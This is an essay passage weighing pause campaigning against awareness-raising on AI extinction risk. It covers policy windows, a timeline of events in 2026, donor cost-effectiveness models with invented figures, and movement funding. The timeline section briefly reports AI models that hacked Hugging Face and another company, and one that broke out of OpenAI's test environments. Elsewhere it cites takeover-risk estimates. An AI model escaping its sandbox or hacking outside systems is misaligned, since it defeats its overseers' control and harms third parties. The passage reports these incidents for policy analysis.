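These ratings are reasonable for PauseAI's reputation and organisation, but they leave out the damage a bad law could do. A campaign can correct the impression that it wants a one-sided pause, but nobody could undo the result if a real one let a careless developer build an uncontrollable superintelligence first. Captured regulation is also harder to reverse than a captured chapter, because companies that profit from the regulation will defend it. The rating for lost money is too optimistic as well, because a donor who changes course next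 year cannot get back the research that went unfunded this year.

Raising awareness can also do irreversible harm. Investors and generals who have learned that AI might bring them enormous power won't forget it, and the companies that early warnings helped to create still exist. But most of that harm has already happened, while the harm from a badly designed pause can still be avoided.

Both strategies could lead to violence, polarisation and lost credibility, because both depend on telling people that AI could kill them. Pause campaigners run a greater risk of getting a harmful law passed, but if a politician changes their proposal, they can object and ask their members to do the same. An awareness-raiser whose viewers start demanding the wrong law can make another video, but many of those viewers will never see it.

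## Timing: acting now or preparing for a crisis

A campaigner who has ten years before anyone builds dangerous AI can train organisers, recover from mistakes and wait for a good opportunity. A campaigner with one year probably has to choose. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, warned that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports this warning alongside slower forecasts, such as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's expectation of superintelligence by 2030, and notes that many people are sceptical.

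The comparison also depends on whether a warning shot comes first. Suppose that such crises come at random, once a year on average, and that a campaign can use one only after it has finished preparing. If preparation takes T years and dangerous AI arrives after D years, the chance of at least one usable crisis is:

1 − e^(−(D − T))

If dangerous AI is one year away, an organiser who needs nine months to build a local group has a 22% chance of getting a crisis they can use, while a broadcaster who needs two months to make a video has a 57% chance. If it is five years away, both have a chance of about 99%. The crisis rate behind these figures is invented, and real crises come in clusters, but the example shows why speed matters so much to people who expect dangerous AI soon. With more time, what a campaign can do with a crisis matters more.

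### Windows, attention cycles and whirlwinds

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments ignore an issue for years and then act on it suddenly. He distinguished the problems that officials are worried about, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and the politics of the moment, such as the public mood or a change of government. These usually develop separately. A policy window is a short period in which advocates can attach a finished proposal to an urgent problem while politicians are willing to act. A disaster or an election can open one, and advocates who start drafting a proposal only then are often too late.

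*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and falls. Experts worry about the problem long before the public does. Then some event alarms people, and they are confident that society can solve the problem quickly. Their enthusiasm fades as they learn how much money and sacrifice a solution would require, and their attention moves to another issue. But agencies and programmes set up at the peak of interest often keep working after the public has lost interest.

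Downs expected this cycle mainly for problems that don't hurt most people directly and that powerful groups benefit from leaving alone. Extinction risk fits both conditions. But he also thought interest fades when a problem stops being exciting, and AI developers keep producing news.

PauseAI takes a more hopeful idea from *This Is an Uprising* (2016), by the activist writers Mark and Paul Engler. In a "moment of the whirlwind", a triggering event brings far more people into a movement than its regular supporters, and demands that seemed impossible become achievable for a short time. Da Rui and Fournes argue that only a movement that already exists can use such a moment. They think that an international pause requires five things:

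1. a public mandate visible enough to make signing politically rewarding
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible choice
3. political will in several major powers
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use
5. the capacity to turn a triggering event into political action.

PauseAI offers to help with the mandate, the political will and the capacity to respond. It mostly leaves elite opinion and the framework to experts and policy organisations.

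### What to have ready when a crisis comes

These ideas lead to conflicting advice. If public interest fades within weeks or months, organisers should build their groups before a crisis, because newcomers will drift away unless they quickly get something to do. But if people can interpret the same event in several ways, awareness-raisers should explain the danger in advance so that the public interprets the event correctly. For example, people who see an AI system's hacking as an ordinary security fault will ask for better cybersecurity, while people who see it as a system doing what its developers tried to prevent may ask whether anyone could stop a more capable one.

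*Explaining the Joke* makes the second argument on behalf of organisers. The volunteer who wrote it feared that American liberals would see AI only as another tool of greedy corporations, and conservatives only as an advantage over China. The longer people hold these views, the more strongly the views will shape how they interpret new evidence, even evidence of AI that nobody controls.

The Engagious focus groups took the Hugging Face incident seriously once a script explained it, which suggests that some of this explaining can wait until a crisis. Awareness-raisers therefore don't have to reach everyone beforehand, but they do need an audience that will listen to them when the crisis comes, and building one also takes time.

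Staying ready for a crisis also costs money in quiet years. Da Rui and Fournes wrote in mid-2026 that PauseAI's funds would last only until October. A donor can save money for a crisis and spend it on advertisements within days, but nobody can train a hundred experienced organisers that quickly. This favours paying for organisers early and keeping part of the advertising budget in reserve.

### Demanding a pause now or later

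Some people who favor an eventual pause think it is too early to demand one. They point out that safety researchers use AI in their work, and that later systems will help them more during a pause. They also argue that a country pausing alone can do so only while it leads its rivals, so it should save that time for the most dangerous period. And if an early pause turns out to have been unnecessary, voters may refuse another when one is needed. *Explaining the Joke* lists a similar objection, that calling for a pause now uses up political capital campaigners will need later.

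People who want a pause as soon as possible reply that nobody can identify the last safe moment. To do that, developers would have to know that their current system is safe and that the next one would be catastrophic, and they don't understand their systems well enough. Governments also need time to negotiate and set up inspections. A first pause might make the next one easier, because officials would already have procedures for it and the public would have seen that governments can stop AI development.

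*Explaining the Joke* illustrates this with a five-minute pause, which is too short for researchers to learn anything. But if the pause were international and enforced, countries would already have agreed on monitoring and accepted some loss of sovereignty, and voters would have cared enough to make their governments do so. With all that in place, a longer pause would be much easier.

One pause might not lead to another. Governments learned a lot from the Covid restrictions of 2020, but they also faced resentment that could make the next restrictions harder to impose. A pause would disrupt most people's lives far less than a lockdown did. But if only one country paused and a rival caught up, opponents would have a good argument against ever pausing again.

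*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. This shows that the government can act fast, which weakens the claim that any pause takes years to arrange. But a company can keep training and using models that it isn't allowed to sell, and an order to American companies doesn't bind Chinese ones.

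Waiting also risks making AI harder to limit. *Explaining the Joke* compares AI with fossil fuels, which would have been much easier to limit before whole economies depended on them. Da Rui and Fournes add that governments are building AI into public services and defence, which will make it harder to act against the suppliers.

However, when to demand a pause is a separate question from when it should begin. If a treaty takes two years to negotiate, someone who wants a pause to begin in 2029 should be demanding it by 2027. The worry about using up a national lead applies to one country pausing alone, not to a treaty. There is therefore a fairly strong case for delaying a national halt, but a weak one for delaying a campaign for an international halt.

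### The summer of 2026

The year 2026 offers a partial test of all this, because several crises followed one another closely.

| Date | What happened | How close it came to a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the company Hugging Face | No policy by itself |
| Late July | AI company employees asked for tools to slow development | Preparation for a slowdown |
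| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic | No policy by itself |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei called for a slower pace | A proposal to slow down |
| 29 September | AI companies signed a White House accord | No limit on development |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a training delay | One company, one training run |
| 30 November | Andy Burnham called for an international agreement | A call for talks, without a halt |

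The incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, was one of several. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the models involved had broken out of OpenAI's internal test environments on other occasions, without reaching another company's systems. News emerged in August that a Meta model had hacked a real company.

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Amodei signed the statement, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Anthropic's endorsement of it.

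Campaigners asked for more that August, when WeMove Europe, a campaign group with more than 700,000 supporters, started a petition with PauseAI. *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) opens with the Meta incident and asks the European Union to lead efforts towards a temporary pause until governments have drafted a global treaty. PauseAI had a demand and a large partner within weeks of the incidents, which is what organisers mean by being ready. The European Union has not adopted the demand.

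Policy specialists had also prepared proposals before the first big incident. On 9 July the AI Futures Project, the non-profit group behind *AI 2027*, had published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make laboratories more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Politicians who wanted a serious slowdown could choose from this plan and the draft treaty of 2025.

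### Why one resignation spread

Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X on a Tuesday, PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports, and criticised both companies for how they were competing. More senior people had given similar warnings before him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares how far three such posts travelled:

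| Who resigned | Company | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

Since the arguments were similar, Lichtenberg looks for the difference in the circumstances. Current Anthropic researchers publicly supported Coxon. Americans had turned against data centres in February and March, and over the summer the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both moved to pause or restrict them. People who already distrusted the industry were probably quicker to pass on a warning about it. The summer's hacking incidents had also made the warning easier to believe.

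Luck may have mattered just as much. In what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade," people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. The claim can be true or false, and something as trivial as the hour of a post may set off the cascade. If so, campaigners can't predict which warning will spread, and they have to be ready for long periods when none does.

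Politicians reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. These politicians spoke without a campaign having to organise voters first, which counts in favour of awareness-raising. However, some may have heard the argument earlier from campaigners.

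Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September but, as Forlini (2026) complained, it did not tell people what to do about the danger. PauseAI UK offered them a way to act. If its surge of sign-ups that month reached 20,000, about one person joined for every 7,500 views, which is a tiny share of the audience but a very large number for the organisation.

### From alarm to a voluntary accord

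Company leaders responded faster than the movement could. Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had already publicly opposed slowing down.

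More incidents followed. On 26 September, Madison Mills's *Scoop* (2026) reported that AI companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Parekh's *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026) reports that OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models for the second time since July. These halts came closer to what PauseAI wants than any policy did that autumn, but a company that halts its own training can restart it at any time.

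Three days later President Trump and six companies, including Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact under which the companies police themselves, with "four layers of controls and auditing" that include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supported building data centres rapidly despite local opposition. More data centres mean more computing power for training, so this part of the outcome was the opposite of a pause.

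Kingdon's theory explains this outcome well. A problem had become urgent, and politicians wanted to be seen responding. The companies had a proposal that they could accept and the president could announce at once, and Amodei says the accord resembles the evaluator scheme he had published 17 days earlier. Supporters of a slowdown also had proposals drafted, but they lacked a government willing to impose them. More explainer videos or marchers might eventually have helped with that, but neither could have changed the president's priorities in three weeks.

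The accord thus came about mainly because of incidents and insiders. Campaigners had added to the public alarm, but none of the accord's terms came from their demands. It is not yet clear whether the accord closes the window. Amodei called it only "a start", and it mentions possible future laws. But Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility", which people could easily take to mean that the problem has been dealt with. Downs would expect many alarmed voters to accept such reassurance, since it requires nothing of them. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline doesn't limit anyone's research, but two governments that tell each other about accidents will find it easier to discuss a treaty.

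### A delay of six weeks, or of three days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights (the numbers that make up a model), and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

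But pause campaigners had not persuaded Amodei (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still describes pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). They think this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so they can use what they learn to make up most of the lost time.

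Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. These waits slow how quickly AI can speed up its own development, and they apply to every new model instead of one training run.

| Measure | Estimated delay, Lifland | Estimated delay, Gould and Bostock |
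|---|---|---|
| Six weeks' delay to one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait for each model | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all office work | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (60–90 in Lifland's estimate) | 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones | 126 days to superintelligence |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives the other estimates. It also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of figures are not independent. Both show that short waits cause little delay, because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day promise to slowing down from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while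 driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

These estimates leave out other benefits. Better security during the delay could stop thieves from copying a dangerous model, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which other companies might copy. Even so, a voluntary delay of a few days falls far short of a pause that lasts until researchers know how to make AI safe. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, so that the United States has time to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

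Campaigners may have made the delay slightly more likely by keeping the subject in the news. Amodei mentions no outside pressure in his account, though a chief executive has reasons not to admit to any. Anthropic's staff probably had more influence, because they could threaten to leave.

### London, and the months after

On the day of Amodei's announcement, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control. Campaigners have a stronger claim to some credit for this than for any other event in this sequence. PauseAI and dozens of parliamentarians had already asked him to act internationally, and PauseAI had held its largest rally nine days before. ControlAI's briefings had also made the issue familiar to many British politicians before Coxon resigned.

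The timing fits the advice to prepare, but it doesn't prove preparation was decisive. Burnham had seen the same incidents as everyone else, and a prime minister can gain standing abroad by leading on AI. His call also fell short of the campaigners' demand, because countries could agree to keep humans in control without stopping anyone from training a more capable model. Still, the call is closer to a treaty process than anything in the White House accord, and PauseAI can now ask for a halt to be on the agenda.

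By early December no government had adopted a general pause on frontier AI. The next opening may come from an election instead of an incident. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They will then decide which bills get hearings. That could help the bill from Sanders and Casar, and could help Amodei's milder proposals even more, since a large company supports them. President Trump could still veto either, and he has promised not to "stifle" AI. Campaigners know roughly when this opening would come, which was not true of any crisis in 2026.

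## Comparing the risk reduction that extra effort buys

A donor with a million dollars, or a volunteer with one free evening a week, can compare the two strategies by how much their contribution to each would lower existential risk. For every policy that governments might adopt, they need to estimate how much the extra effort would raise the chance of adoption and how much risk the policy would remove.

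risk reduction = (Δp₁ × r₁) + (Δp₂ × r₂) + … − h

Here Δp is the change in a policy's probability, r is the percentage-point drop in existential risk that the policy would cause, and h is the expected harm, for example from a national pause that lets a careless developer get ahead. Dividing the result by the cost gives the risk reduction per dollar. The links from hearing to politicians' response determine Δp, and the last link determines r. If two policies would prevent the same catastrophe, the donor should count that benefit only once.

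### Many policies a little, or one policy more

Raising awareness without backing a particular policy may make many policies slightly more likely. Suppose that explainer videos raise the chance of a pause treaty and of four milder laws by the same small amount, while pause campaigners raise only the chance of the treaty. If the treaty would remove 20 points of risk and each law 1 point, the five policies would remove 24 points in total. The campaigners then reduce risk more if they raise the treaty's chance by more than 1.2 times as much as the videos do. If each law would remove 5 points, the total is 40, and the campaigners have to raise the treaty's chance by more than twice as much.

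People who think only a halt would remove much risk should therefore lean towards pause campaigning, and people who trust guardrails should lean towards raising awareness. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from summer 2026, reports a very high estimate of what a halt would achieve. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in roughly today's conditions and 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement, though he has since estimated a smaller reduction. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), the researcher Michael Dickens guesses that milder regulations won't prevent extinction, so he sees nearly all the value in such an agreement.

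If organised voters would also support milder measures, as da Rui and Fournes expect, the campaigners need a smaller effect on the treaty to reduce risk more than awareness-raisers do. Awareness-raising would likewise compare better if worried voters eventually demanded a treaty without anyone suggesting one.

### Two donors who disagree about one thing

Ana and Ben each have $1 million to give. They share the following assumptions, all of them invented:

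- Without their money, a pause treaty has a 5% chance and strict guardrails have a 20% chance.
- The treaty would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points, and guardrails would lower it by 4.
- Spending $1 million on broadcasting would increase the number of voters who take the danger seriously by 2%, which helps both policies.
- Spending $1 million on pause campaigning would increase the number of organised supporters who reliably contact politicians by 5%, which helps only the treaty.
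- The expected harm is 0.002 points for broadcasting and 0.004 for campaigning.

They disagree only about whether awareness or organisation is more lacking. Ana gives awareness a weight of 0.8 and organisation 0.2. With these weights, 10% more worried voters would make each policy 8% more likely than it was, while 10% more organised supporters would make the treaty only 2% more likely. Ben thinks enough voters are already worried, so he swaps the two weights.

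If Ana is right, 2% more worried voters make each policy 1.6% more likely than it was. The treaty's chance rises from 5% to 5.08%, and the chance of guardrails from 20% to 20.32%. The risk falls by 0.0008 × 20 + 0.0032 × 4 = 0.0288 points, or 0.0268 after subtracting the harm. The other results follow in the same way:

| Risk reduction from $1 million, in percentage points | Awareness-raising | Pause campaigning |
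|---|---|---|
| Ana: awareness is missing | 0.0268 | 0.0060 |
| Ben: organisation is missing | 0.0052 | 0.0360 |

Ana thinks awareness-raising is more than four times as good, and Ben thinks pause campaigning is about seven times as good. Halving or doubling any one of the shared assumptions doesn't change either ranking. But if either of them cuts the weight on the link they favour from 0.8 to 0.4 and gives the rest to the other link, their ranking reverses. The strategies are equally good when awareness has a weight of about 0.56.

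The weights thus matter most, but some of the other inputs could be wrong by much more than a factor of two. If $1 million would increase the number of organised supporters by more than about 15%, rather than the assumed 5%, even Ana should pay for organisers. This is plausible, since $1 million is more than PauseAI spent in its first three years.

Real campaigners have the same disagreement. ControlAI plans to inform both lawmakers and the public about the danger from superintelligence. One critic commenting on the plan framed the objection as "mistake vs conflict theory". Mistake theorists, who will tend to agree with Ana, think that leaders make bad decisions because they misunderstand a problem. Conflict theorists, who will tend to agree with Ben, think that people with opposing interests are fighting over the problem, so the side with more power wins.

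PauseAI UK's position is close to Ben's. It doesn't think persuading more of the public is the work it is best placed to do, because other organisations already spend a lot on mass communication and it expects progress in AI to worry people anyway. Instead, it tries to make the most of whatever concern exists.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* is closer to Ana's position, but it is mainly about policymakers. Its writer, who runs a think tank and admits to having a stake in the question, estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. According to the essay, 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but only about three push for safety even at some disadvantage to themselves. Ben would expect so few of the 40 to do so. The silence of the other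 495 members could support either view.

### What the next dollar adds

Donors need to know a strategy's marginal value, which is what the next dollar adds, because the average value of past spending can be misleading. In the Michigan experiment, for example, the legislators whom constituents called received 22, 33 or 65 calls each. Those who received 65 changed their votes slightly less than the others. The difference could be chance, but it suggests that the first 20 or so calls had most of the effect. A campaigner who assumed that every call had the average effect would waste volunteers' time.

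The next dollar may instead achieve more than the last one. Dickens's *Where I Am Donating in 2025* attributes most of the expected value of protests to the small chance that they grow very large, perhaps after a warning shot. In that case, a donor could reasonably fund protests that achieve nothing visible this year, but without visible results it would be hard to tell which protests are worth funding.

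Da Rui and Fournes describe what PauseAI would do with three different budgets:

| Yearly budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The executive team and two training conferences, with no growth |
| About $1 million | Two more regional organisers, directors of operations, policy and fundraising, and more support for chapters |
| About $3.5 million | Five new regional organisers instead of two, a content team, public affairs staff and the first paid campaigns |

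A donation that keeps PauseAI from closing would save a network that took three years to build. A further donation might help pay an organiser, who can train others. Da Rui and Fournes report that newcomers already arrive faster than the federation can take them in, which suggests that money limits its growth. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large, effective movement in under two years, though he made that forecast while asking for the money.

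It is also unclear whether ControlAI's later hires would achieve as much as its first. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* credits roughly three policy advisers with winning 125 parliamentary supporters in 16 months, or about 31 per adviser per year. ControlAI expects later hires to do at least as well because they inherit a tested method. But the lawmakers who agreed to meet first were probably the most receptive, and another backbencher's signature may add less than each of the first hundred did.

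### When each strategy makes the other more valuable

Two strategies are complements if more of one raises the value of the other. Suppose that the political pressure in a district equals the number of worried voters, in thousands, times the number of organisers who can tell them what to do. With 50,000 worried voters and two organisers, the pressure is 50 × 2 = 100. Another thousand worried voters would raise it to 102, and another organiser to 150. The organiser is the better buy unless one costs more than 25 times as much as persuading a thousand voters. If there were 50 organisers and 2,000 worried voters, another thousand voters would instead add 25 times as much pressure as another organiser.

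The strategies are substitutes if one can have the same effects as the other. For example, a broadcaster who gets viewers to email their representatives does some of an organiser's work, and a march that gets on television partly replaces an advert. If the strategies were perfect substitutes, donors should fund whichever is cheaper.

The evidence fits better with campaigning and raising awareness being complements than substitutes, though not perfectly. For example, PauseAI UK's surge of sign-ups in September required both a warning from outside the group and a group for alarmed people to join.

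Even when two activities are complements, the best split between them can be uneven. On Ana's assumptions, before subtracting harms, 1% more worried voters are worth 7.2 times as much as 1% more organised supporters. If both groups grow in proportion to the money spent on them, she should want about $7 to go to awareness for every $1 that goes to organising. On Ben's assumptions, organisers should get a little over twice as much as broadcasters. Each should give to whichever side has less than its share, even if they think that side matters less overall.

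### Who has the money now

Pause campaigners have very little money. PauseAI has averaged just under $200,000 a year. Its British chapter costs around £100,000 a year, which PauseAI paid until mid-2026. PauseAI US had a staff of three and a projected budget of $440,000, according to *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, and wanted to raise $1 million for 2026. The French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and pays its own staff, so some groups can raise money from supporters.

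ControlAI, which mostly informs lawmakers and the public, is larger. It had fewer than 15 staff in 2025, worked with creators with a total of more than 20 million subscribers, and helped bring about 18 media articles. 80,000 Hours spent about $334,000 on its first two videos. The Future of Life Institute's $8 million advertising campaign is the largest item, at more than 12 times the combined yearly spending of PauseAI and PauseAI US.

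If those adverts count as awareness-raising, broadcasters have about $13 for every $1 that pause organisers have. Ana wants a ratio of $7 to $1, so her next dollar should go to organisers. But the adverts focus on harms such as AI raising children, and may not make viewers more worried about extinction. Excluding them leaves only the two 80,000 Hours videos in the count, which cost about half as much as a year of pause organising, so Ana should pay for more videos. Both comparisons also leave out a lot, such as the book and documentary on the awareness side and Irreplaceable's walkout on the organising side.

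News coverage raises awareness at no cost to donors. The incidents of 2026 probably worried more people than any campaign could afford to reach, which favours spending on organisers rather than on publicity. However, a movement may have to reach a certain size before politicians notice it. If so, doubling a group with a few volunteers in each city might achieve almost nothing, and Ben's assumption that more organised supporters always help would be too optimistic.

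Both strategies receive little funding compared with research. *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, a 2025 review by Dickens commissioned by Rethink Priorities, cites rough estimates that work to get safety measures adopted receives less than a tenth as much funding as research. More money for one strategy therefore doesn't have to come from the other.

### Why funders give or refuse

PauseAI US ran short of money in late 2024, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of AI safety, gave it nothing in its main round after several smaller grants. But the fund has supported related work, offering to match up to $1.3 million in 2025 donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and planned to expand its communications team.

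Dickens suggests that large funders may have a good reason to avoid funding protests. If one rich foundation pays for them, opponents can call the movement a fake grassroots campaign. Small donors don't create that problem, so he thinks they should pay for protests. Explainer videos carry less of this risk, because viewers don't expect a film to represent the public.

Other reasons are weaker. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* criticizes funders for treating repetition as redundancy, although politicians usually need to hear a warning several times from independent people before they believe it. The essay also argues that research has higher status and seems safer to fund, because a useless paper only wastes effort while advocacy can backfire. The risk of backfiring does justify some caution, since it is the harm term in the formula.

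### How donors and evaluators rank the options

In his review, Dickens ranked talking to policymakers and drafting legislation among his four top ideas, and listed peaceful protests and media work as honourable mentions. He expects a very good media project to be more cost-effective than a protest, but thinks such projects need exceptional talent, while organising a protest needs only some skill. He spent three months on the whole review and calls his comparison of protests with policymaker outreach a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

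Two months later he announced that he would give $40,000 to PauseAI US. He had ranked protests below lobbying, but he was now choosing among specific organisations, and he finds lobbying hard to evaluate because most of the information comes from the lobbyists. PauseAI US was organising protests and letter-writing campaigns that he thought almost nobody else in the United States was running, and no grantmakers supported it. He declined to rate video projects because he didn't know how to evaluate them, so his donation doesn't mean he judged pause campaigning to be better than awareness-raising.

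Another donor could reject his choice because of h. A commenter on *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, his review from the previous year, accused PauseAI US of deception and other risky behaviour, called donations to it net-negative, and advised him to give to PauseAI instead. If the commenter is right, the lack of other funders is not a reason to give to PauseAI US.

The most detailed cost estimate is Dickens's *Writing Your Representatives*, which uses the Michigan and New Hampshire experiments to model the cost of changing the outcome of a vote. It values a volunteer's time at about $26 per message.

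| Legislature | Median cost | Cost at the average rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | $440,000 | $130,000 | $31,000 to $3.8 million |
| California | $3.1 million | $930,000 | $220,000 to $27 million |
| US Congress | $58 million | $17 million | $4 million to $500 million |

The average rate is cheaper because the model averages votes changed per dollar, not dollars per vote. Suppose that changing a vote costs either $10 million or $100 million, with equal probability. A million dollars then buys either 0.1 or 0.01 votes, an average of 0.055, or about one vote per $18 million. This average is right for expected value, but Dickens himself points out that it makes a strategy look better the less anyone knows about it.

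The model covers only campaigns of normal size, so it doesn't show that spending $58 million on letters would buy a law. By its estimate, 2,000 emails about a single federal bill, as many as the Siliconversations video produced, would have about a 0.1% chance of changing the outcome. Broadcasters and organisers can both generate such emails, so the model gives no reason to prefer either strategy. It does give a reason to work on state laws, if these would reduce risk by a similar amount.

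*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, says that about $50 million a year would give ControlAI a concrete chance of achieving an international prohibition on superintelligence in the next few years. Another version of the post is titled *USD50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. If it took three years and a ban removed 20 points of risk, as in the example, $150 million would buy an expected reduction of 2 points, or 0.013 points per million dollars. That is between Ana's and Ben's figures for pause campaigning. A commenter on the second version thought 10% was an enormous overestimate. At 1%, the reduction per dollar would be a tenth as large.

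In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, 50 people with experience of AI alignment or grantmaking compared the value of "good video explainers" and other goods by judgement alone. A commenter calculated from the results that 32.5 explainers were worth as much as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or about $250,000 each, and as much as moving American AI policy from the 50th to the 55th percentile of possible outcomes. The commenter thought this value was absurdly low for the policy change. Another commenter preferred the 32.5 explainers, though the two may have been imagining different policies. The survey's author warns against using the figures as more than a rough starting point.

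Ozden estimated that the climate protest movement Extinction Rebellion had prevented seven times as much greenhouse gas per pound spent as a leading climate charity, with a 90% interval from 0.2 to 18 times. The protests may therefore have been far more cost-effective than the charity, or only a fifth as cost-effective. The estimate depends on how much credit the protests deserve for policies that others were already working on.

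A donor who doubts that either strategy can raise concern could instead support policies that reduce the risk while also serving goals politicians already have. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests this approach, which takes the level of interest in AI safety as fixed. It does not depend on raising concern first, but it is unlikely to produce a pause.

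### How the answer depends on skills, country and audience

Volunteers also have to consider what they are good at. A gifted presenter who could reach a million people would probably waste that talent by handing out leaflets every weekend. But most people can't make a popular video and can visit a representative or help run a local group. For them, organising is often the better choice, even if the best broadcasts do more good per hour.

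People don't need to be natural campaigners. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a volunteer who works in IT automation and had never done advocacy reported feeling unsuited to it in temperament and skill, but thought it worthwhile because so few others were doing it. An Australian maths teacher with no political connections found that emailing and meeting politicians gradually changed some minds, though "way too gradually". Neither had a technical skill that would have done more good elsewhere, whereas a talented safety researcher would give up more by switching to campaigning.

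A campaigner's country matters because politicians mostly listen to their own constituents, and only Americans can vote a senator out. Videos can reach people abroad more easily, so broadcasting may suit someone in a small country who wants to influence American policy, while an American in a swing district is unusually valuable as an organiser. Dickens considers the United States and China the most important countries, but can't confidently recommend advocacy in China, where the government distrusts outside groups and can permanently exclude them. He notes that campaigners have had the most success in Britain, which has less direct control over the leading companies but can offer other countries a model.

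The value of extra effort also depends on whom someone can reach. HIC, an American group founded in January 2026 to build support for an international agreement, especially wants students, parents and people in smaller cities or rural areas. A volunteer in one of those places would add much more than another in San Francisco, because the local representative may never have met a constituent who worries about AI. A doctor or pastor whose neighbours already trust them may be able to both raise awareness and campaign, by explaining the danger to people who would ignore a stranger's video and then bringing ten of them to meet their representative.
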